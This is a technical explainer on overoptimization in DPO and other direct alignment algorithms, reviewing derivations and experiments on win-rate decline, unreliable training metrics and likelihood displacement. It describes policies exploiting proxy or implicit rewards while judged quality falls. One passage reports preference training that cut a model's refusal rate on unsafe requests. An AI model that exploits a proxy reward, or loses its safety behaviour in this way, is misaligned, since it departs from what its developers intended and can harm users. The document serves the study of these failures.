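# Length exploitation and overoptimization in DPO and other direct alignment algorithms

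## How DPO learns from preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers had been using to turn text predictors into assistants. DPO is the best-known of the direct alignment algorithms, which train a model directly on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Developers still use DPO. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that went through two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with one pass of DPO over about 1,000 pairs, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists DPO among the three usual parts of post-training.

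DPO also has a well-documented fault. Past some point, further training makes the model's responses worse while the training loss keeps improving, and the responses often become far longer than those in the training data. This is surprising given DPO's design, but understanding why requires knowing how RLHF works and which parts of it DPO removes.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

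A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt x. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which the literature calls a policy.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Good answers are expensive to collect, though, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. So in the next step the fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge (a person or another model) picks one. The prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ together form a preference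 pair.

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the choices come from. RLHF and DPO both normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the gap matters: adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction at all. The DPO derivation depends on this.

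The model simplifies human preferences by giving each response a single score. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ, and a single score per response can't express either.

### What RLHF optimizes

RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a second network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra output for a single number, and training adjusts its scores until the judge's recorded choices are as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Then the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scores well. The quantity to maximize is

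average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. To compute it, we draw many responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and average the results.

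Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50 percent. A policy that gives them 80 and 20 percent has a divergence of 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always produces a response the reference policy would produce once in a thousand tries has a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

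The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable near the responses it was trained on. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

### From that objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this maximization has an exact solution in theory, and that the solution can replace the reward model. Lambert goes through the four steps of algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

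**The optimal policy.** The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the two terms merge into one average, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log[ π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because it does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). What is left is a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

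π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. As a recipe this is useless, since nobody can sum over every possible response to get Z(x).

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The logarithm in the first term is the log-ratio. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt.

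The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x), which is intractable to compute, is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

**The loss.** Put the model in training, π, where π⋆ stood, and choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss to minimize is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

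and training averages it over the dataset. β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward, because it sits exactly where the reward model's score sat before. The difference inside the brackets, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is the margin. Other direct alignment algorithms, such as IPO and SLiC, keep the margin and put a different function around it.

### One pair, with numbers

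The probabilities in this example are invented and much larger than those of real responses. The reference policy gives the chosen response 0.010 and the rejected response 0.020. Training starts from the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Some steps later, the policy gives the chosen response 0.015 and the rejected response 0.010. The log-ratios are then ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 0.5 = −0.693, a difference of 1.099. With β = 0.1, the default of the 2023 paper, the margin is 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.110, and the loss drops to 0.640.

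The gradient for a pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β·σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the rejected response being the better one. It has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.473, so this pair now has slightly less weight, and a pair with a negative margin would have more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model could degenerate.

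For the implicit reward to assign this choice a probability of 90 percent, the margin must reach ln 9, about 2.2. At β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio difference of 22, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. At β = 0.5, the value in the paper's summarization experiments, they need to grow only 81-fold. Even the larger increase can come from small changes per token. If both responses are 100 tokens long, it is enough to make each token of the chosen response about 12 percent more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10 percent less probable.

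### Why β is not a limit

A smaller β thus allows more drift, but no value of β fixes a distance, because β only sets the penalty per unit of divergence and a large enough reward advantage can outweigh it. In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely responses, suppose β = 1. If the better response has a reward advantage of 1, the optimal policy gives it 73 percent probability, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. If the advantage is 10, the probability rises to 99.995 percent and the divergence to almost 0.69 nats, the most this prompt allows. A hard limit would mean maximizing reward subject to a divergence of at most K, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In work on DPO, "KL budget" usually means the distance a policy has actually moved under a given β.

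DPO also applies the KL penalty indirectly. Reinforcement learning samples responses during training and applies the penalty to each one. The DPO loss has no such term and contains only the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi observe that the KL constraint therefore holds at the optimal solution but not throughout training. Lambert describes the final distance in DPO as static: the dataset and β imply a target distance, and training moves directly toward it without adjusting the penalty.

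### How far the equivalence with RLHF holds

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the closed form assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. DPO instead learns the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

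Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best response. The policy's average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The example shows that this failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it happens in language models, which have far more than one parameter.

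In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the role of the reference policy. The margin measures improvement over the reference policy, regardless of which response the reference policy prefers. In the pair above, a policy that gives the chosen response 0.012 and the rejected one 0.016 has a positive margin and a lower loss (0.673) than at the start, yet it still favors the rejected response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only when the reference policy is good enough for the RLHF optimum to rank every pair correctly. That conclusion seems too strong, because the substitution in the derivation doesn't need this condition, and Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF would also favor the rejected response in these cases. But the example does show that the DPO loss can fall without the model coming to prefer the better answer.

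### Overoptimization with an explicit reward model

Researchers knew before DPO that RLHF could optimize a policy too far against its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its score as the gold measure of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.

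As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. This is overoptimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while gold quality stalls or declines. The gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning and d(a − b d) under best-of-n sampling, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for each setting. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

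Adding a KL penalty did not help much. It raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance but did not change gold quality at that distance, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues more recently examined how the amount of preference data matters, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold quality grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If that is right, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

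*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) describes two common explanations for the decline. The first is that during reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data and may give high scores to bad ones, which the policy then learns to produce. The second is that the reward model has learned to reward a feature that only correlated with quality in its training data, so the policy produces more and more of that feature.

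### What is left to overoptimize in DPO

Both explanations involve a separate reward model and a policy that searches for responses the reward model overrates. DPO has neither, and it doesn't generate or score new responses during training. It looks like supervised classification on a fixed dataset, so one might expect only ordinary overfitting after too many passes over the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) write in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that overoptimization is harder to define without an explicit reward model. The workable definition relies on a measure of gold quality from outside the training run, such as how often a strong judge prefers the model's responses to a fixed set of answers.

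In the dialogue experiment of the original DPO paper, the win rate fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether this was overoptimization. Later experiments on DPO found the full pattern, in which the win rate rises and then falls.

The simplified theory of Aouad and colleagues explains part of this. Their upper bound on the gain applies to any policy that learns from a given number of comparisons, with or without a reward model. The bound can explain why quality stops rising, but not why it falls. The only remaining candidate for a proxy is the implicit reward, which is trained on the same labels and with the same logistic loss as an explicit reward model would be. But the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it is hard to see at first how the policy could exploit it.

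## Quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from its starting point

The decline in quality is easy to produce in an experiment, however the policy might exploit its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues established the pattern in a 2024 scaling study. They trained the same models many times with different values of β, recorded how far each one moved from its reference policy, and had a stronger model judge what it wrote.

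### How the 2024 study measured distance and quality

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. Each pair consists of two summaries of the same post and a label for the better one. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on TL;DR summaries to produce its reference policy, then trained it on the preference pairs with one of three losses (DPO, IPO or SLiC) and one of seven values of β. Across the three model sizes, this made 63 combinations. Each run passed through the data once, and they evaluated the model at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end.

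Each evaluation used 256 held-out posts. The model summarized each post, and the log-ratios of those summaries gave an estimate of the KL divergence. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order because model judges tend to favor one position. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won, and it serves as a proxy for gold quality.

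With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Rafailov and colleagues trained only one model per combination because of cost, and they report no error bars. A gap of two or three points between neighboring models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The overall result is still convincing because the same rise and fall recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β.

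### The shape of the curves

Lowering β or training for longer moves a model further from its reference policy, and in both cases quality rises and then falls.

For models at the end of the epoch, lowering β from its largest value increases the KL divergence and, at first, the win rate. Past some point, lowering β further still increases the divergence but reduces the win rate. All three losses show this rise and fall, though IPO diverges less than the other two at a given β.

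Within a single run with a small β, the divergence climbs almost without interruption throughout the epoch, but the win rate peaks after about 25 percent of the data and then falls. The peak comes after 23,000 pairs, or about 180 updates at the study's batch size of 128, which is only about 30 updates after the learning rate reaches its full value. The position of the peak is approximate because there are so few checkpoints.

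This timing doesn't fit ordinary overfitting from too many passes over the data, because the summaries get worse within a single pass, when the model sees each pair only once.

To check their results on a different task, Rafailov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using only DPO and SLiC. Both methods showed the same trend of win rate against KL divergence.

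### Smaller models drift further and peak sooner

At the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model ended at a much higher KL divergence than the two larger models. Its win rate was also lower and began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to overoptimization. A value of β that prevents overoptimization in one model may therefore be too small for a smaller model.

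This looks at odds with earlier work on RLHF. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same fixed reward model. The larger policy gained less from the optimization because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Policy size barely affected overoptimization, while reward model size affected it considerably.

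The two results are probably compatible. In RLHF, a developer can enlarge the policy without enlarging the reward model. In DPO, the policy also serves as the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. If this explanation is right, the Pythia result reflects the known benefit of a larger reward model. Neither study tested it, and testing it in DPO would be hard because the two sizes can't be varied separately.

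### A formula for the hump

Rafailov and colleagues next tried the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

with the win rate as R and, as before, the square root of the KL divergence as d. (Both papers write the constants a and b as α and β, but that β has nothing to do with the coefficient in the DPO loss.) The constant a is the gain per unit of distance when d = 1, and the term b log d reduces this gain as the distance grows.

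To find the peak, take the derivative and set it to zero:

Setting the derivative R′(d) = a − b log d − b to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so R(d) peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative for positive b, so this is a maximum. Substituting the peak distance into the formula gives the peak's height, which is b times that distance.

Suppose, with invented values, that a fit gives a = 36 and b = 15, with R in percentage points. The peak is then at d = exp(a/b − 1) = exp(1.4) = 4.06, which is a KL divergence of 16.4 nats, and R is 15 × 4.06, or about 61 percent, there.

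| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 51% |
| 4.06 | 16.4 | 61% |
| 6 | 36 | 55% |
| 8 | 64 | 38% |
| 11.0 | 122 | 0% |

The proportions are the same for any positive a and b. The curve reaches 85 percent of its peak height at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence. Past the peak, it falls to 61 percent at four times the peak's divergence and to zero at about 7.4 times. If the formula holds, stopping early sacrifices little quality, because the last 15 percent of the rise takes three quarters of the divergence.

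However, the predicted peak is sensitive to small changes in a and b, because its position depends exponentially on a/b. In the example, raising a by 10 percent, to 39.6, moves the predicted peak from 16.4 to 26.6 nats.

The curve's root-mean-square error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well as the curve. This is evidence for plotting the hump against d, but it doesn't show that the logarithm belongs in the formula. The result is weaker than the one for RLHF, where the best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves had different forms.

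The formula also can't be right near the starting point, because it gives R = 0 at d = 0. Gao and colleagues could arrange this by shifting their scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, but the initial policy's win rate is above zero because the fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons. They also doubted the formula near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

The two studies also tested their curves differently. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues report how closely their curve fits the runs they had. For DPO, the curve summarizes a finished set of runs well, but a developer still has to train and evaluate several models to find the peak.

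Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve a policy and to overoptimize it, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. A DPO model and an RLHF model that are both 16 nats from their starting points may be at very different points on their quality curves.

### Larger and newer models

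The 2024 study tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on one dataset of short summaries. Later experiments cover larger models and other tasks.

The largest models here are Cohere's Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained for *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs covering many kinds of instructions, and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other companies' models. The paper tracks the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs instead of KL divergence.

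The best models had a moderate gap between the two log-probabilities. Larger gaps often went with worse answers, especially for DPO and IPO after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback. The pattern also appeared in the 35-billion-parameter model on the private data, so it isn't confined to small models. Shi and colleagues fitted win probability as a function of the chosen response's log-probability, and a quadratic had about 25 percent less error than a straight line at both sizes. This adds little evidence, because a quadratic can always fit at least as well as a line.

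*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent replication, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Anthropic dialogue data with GPT-5.2 as the judge. DPO's win rate against the reference policy again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar early peak in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after 30 to 40 percent of the data at β = 0.01.

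The steepest decline with exact figures is in Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the TL;DR pairs, using β = 0.01, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. The trained model won 51.8 percent of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two, and 34.7 percent after four, by which point it was clearly worse than before training.

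This decline came with repeated passes, which can cause overfitting, but repetition alone doesn't explain it. When Pipano and colleagues trained with a modified loss that pulls harder on responses whose probability has fallen, the win rate stayed between 50.6 and 51.0 percent over the same four epochs, so the loss matters too. They tested one model on one dataset and updated only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), so the size of the drop may not carry over to other settings.

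None of these experiments used human judges. They measured gold quality with GPT-4 models, GPT-5.2 and several reward models, so a quirk of any one model is unlikely to have produced all the declines. But the models could share a bias, such as one toward longer answers, and that could move the measured peak away from the point where people would rate the answers best.

### Runs without a decline

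Not every DPO run gets worse. In another experiment on the same dialogue data, He and colleagues report a DPO run whose win rate peaked at 84.7 percent and finished at 84.4 percent. They evaluated about 1,000 responses, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 0.3-point drop is well within the noise. A second DPO run, with settings chosen for comparison with their own method, finished at its peak of 83.1 percent. The largest Pythia model showed little or no decline with IPO.

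These results are consistent with a rise and then a fall in quality. He and colleagues searched over six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.5, and four learning rates, and choosing the best settings from such a search also selects runs that stop near the peak. Quality declines when a developer goes past the peak by using too small a β or too many updates. In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, even β = 0.01 did no harm in the first epoch, although it also brought almost no gain.

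However, the search needs a measure of quality, so a judge has to read responses from each candidate model. This adds work to a method whose appeal is its simplicity. It would be easier to stop when a metric from the training run itself got worse.

### The usual training metrics give no warning

During DPO training, developers normally watch the loss and the implicit reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues plotted both against win rate for all their checkpoints. They found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the pairs better and write better summaries. It disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did, whereas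 in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning a lower loss usually means a better model.

A starker example comes from the 2026 replication by He and colleagues, in which accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising with KL divergence even as the win rate fell. Judged by performance on unseen examples, the usual standard in machine learning, training was still going well.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference policy, but moved in opposite directions once it was far away. Ranking accuracy is stricter than implicit reward accuracy. It counts a pair as correct only if the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. If implicit reward accuracy behaves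 similarly, a weak correlation with win rate over all checkpoints could hide a strong one early in training. Accuracy would still be of little help in choosing when to stop, because it doesn't reveal on its own which phase the model is in.

Another candidate is the probability of the chosen responses. It often falls during DPO training, which sounds like a sign of trouble, given that these are the responses the model is supposed to learn from. But some fall is unavoidable in the usual setup. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average log-ratio over such samples is

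average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses from π₀ = −KL(π₀ ‖ π),

the negative of a KL divergence, this time with the two policies in the opposite order. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and can only go down as the policy moves. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this quantity, they got the same hump. The falling probability is one more measure of distance. It accompanies the improvement as well as the decline, and it has no visible turning point at the peak.

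The most promising signal so far comes from Shi and colleagues, who took the ten most probable next tokens at each step and calculated the entropy of their probabilities. This entropy is high when the ten are about equally likely and low when one dominates. In DPO and IPO runs it rose at first and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. A developer can compute the entropy without a judge, and Shi and colleagues suggest using it to stop training early. However, the turning point and the peak may not coincide in every run, and the signal depends on the loss. With the SLiC-type loss, the entropy kept rising while the answers got worse, and the warning sign was instead a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens.

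*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a simple reason why accuracy on the preference pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers. Accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of responses, and the trained model may hardly ever produce either response in a pair. But the win rate depends on what the model actually writes. An implicit reward can rank the responses in the fixed pairs well and the model's own responses badly.

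He and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. Their method adds a second term to DPO that uses the implicit reward to score new responses from the model, so they checked how reliable those scores were. At several points in training, they sampled two new responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and compared the implicit reward's ranking with GPT-5.2's. The two rankings agreed on 60.3 percent of pairs a fifth of the way through the epoch and on 54.6 percent at the end, where guessing would give 50 percent. Part of the drop could come from the responses rather than the reward, since two responses from a better-trained model may be closer in quality and harder to rank. But even at its best, the implicit reward was a poor guide to the quality of the model's own responses.

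## Why training on fixed pairs leaves the model free to drift

The implicit reward ranks the model's own responses poorly because the preference pairs constrain so few of them. The 92,000 pairs in the summarization data label at most 184,000 responses, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ 50-token responses to a single prompt. The DPO loss contains only the labeled responses, so the probabilities of all the others change only as a side effect of training. Proofs about simplified models show how much drift this permits, and experiments show that trained networks drift, but how much each mechanism contributes to the decline in win rates is less certain.

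### Very different policies can have the same loss

In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Suppose the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two conflicting labels, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁, and no pair contains y₃.

The reference probabilities cancel, so the margin for the first label is m = β log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] and the margin for the other is −m. The total loss, −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 2 ln 2 (about 1.386). Every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability therefore minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives y₃.

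| π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) | Loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 1.386 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.386 | 1.08 |

Rafailov and colleagues write the two extremes as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The zeros are best read as limits, because the margin is undefined when y₁ and y₂ both have a probability of exactly zero.

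The last policy in the table puts almost all its probability on y₃, a response that nobody has judged. At β = 0.1, this is equivalent to giving y₃ a reward 0.69 higher than the other two, so under Bradley-Terry it would win two thirds of comparisons with either. When β is small, a modest error in the reward of an unlabeled response is enough to give it nearly all the probability.

The same reasoning applies to larger datasets. The log-ratios of all possible responses to all prompts form one long vector. A pair's margin is β times the product of this vector and a row with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. Stacking these rows gives a matrix with one row per pair and one column per possible response. Because the matrix has far more columns than rows, the log-ratios can change in many ways without changing any margin. These changes form the null space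 of the matrix.

Rafailov and colleagues adapt a proof by Hejna and colleagues to show that the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on out-of-distribution responses. The proof requires every prompt to have at least one response outside the dataset, which is nearly always true. It also requires the null space to contain a change that involves only labeled responses. From any minimum, one can then lower the probability of some labeled responses without changing any margin, and move that probability to an unlabeled response.

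The null-space condition, which they describe as the harder one and use conflicting labels to satisfy, holds for any dataset, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the labeled responses to a prompt by the same amount changes no margin. The conflicting labels give the loss a minimum to start from. If the labels are consistent and the policy is flexible enough to fit them all, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum.

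In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its lower limit if the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero while the chosen responses keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses outside the dataset. They point out that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't rule it out.

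*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a small error in the implicit rewards leaves room for drift. Suppose the best policy would give all its probability to two labeled responses, and the implicit rewards of both are too low by 0.01. The margin between them is still exactly right, but each response's probability is multiplied by exp(−0.01/β). Other responses get the lost probability, which is 9.5 percent of the total at β = 0.1 and 63 percent at β = 0.01.

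If the trained policy gives some probability to responses outside the training pairs and the reference policy gives them none, the KL divergence is infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so their divergence is finite, but it can still be very large. Unlike DPO, RLHF guarantees that the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates.

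These proofs show only that the loss permits drift. To test whether a network drifts in training, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with one of three values of β.

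With all three losses, much of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, mostly to a few of them. The probability of the labeled sequences could fall considerably. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, which is expected if the loss doesn't determine where it should go. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so we can't infer much from it about the size of the shift in a model trained on tens of thousands of pairs.

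### Both responses in a pair can lose probability

A margin can grow while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave the chosen response a probability of 0.010 and the rejected one 0.020. Suppose training lowers these to 0.005 and 0.001. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, below the 0.640 reached when the chosen response rose to 0.015. The two responses have lost four fifths of their combined probability, which has shifted to other responses.

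*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply lowers the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses. It links this to how developers build preference datasets, which can contain pairs as similar as "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler."

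If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference policy, their average log-probability should fall somewhat as the trained policy moves away from it. Song and colleagues object that developers often use the reference policy to generate both responses in a pair. In that case, the average log-probability across all the responses has to fall, but the average for the chosen ones could still rise if the average for the rejected ones fell enough. A fall for the chosen responses is therefore common but not mathematically necessary.

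The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is also a poor measure of quality, because it accompanies both the rise in win rate and the later decline. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, models that assigned lower likelihood to chosen responses wrote more varied answers, which seemed to help up to a point. Models that assigned them higher likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions. Shi and colleagues also added a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of chosen responses. Answer quality changed little where the term barely changed the likelihood, and raising the likelihood too far could make answers worse.

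Which responses gain the lost probability matters more. Razin and colleagues studied this by using DPO to train three language models to prefer one token to another, with a single prompt and one-token answers in each run. They recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless, because variants such as "yes" gained probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and some of the lost probability went to "Yes".

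Their explanation starts from how a model chooses a token. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state, and scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

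Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes", and that the first coordinate represents negation. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1), which has no negation component. Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1. Training therefore makes "Yes" more probable relative to "No", although "Yes" is not in the pair.

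For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, but gained probability in the subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

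Probability can also move to harmful responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity between responses, the refusal rate no longer fell. This is the clearest evidence that displacement can damage a real language model, though they acknowledge that it may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

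Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give another reason why the probability of chosen responses might start to fall late in training. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response is π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, and they argue that training then mostly suppresses rejected responses. Chosen responses become less likely too, because they share words and patterns with the rejected ones.

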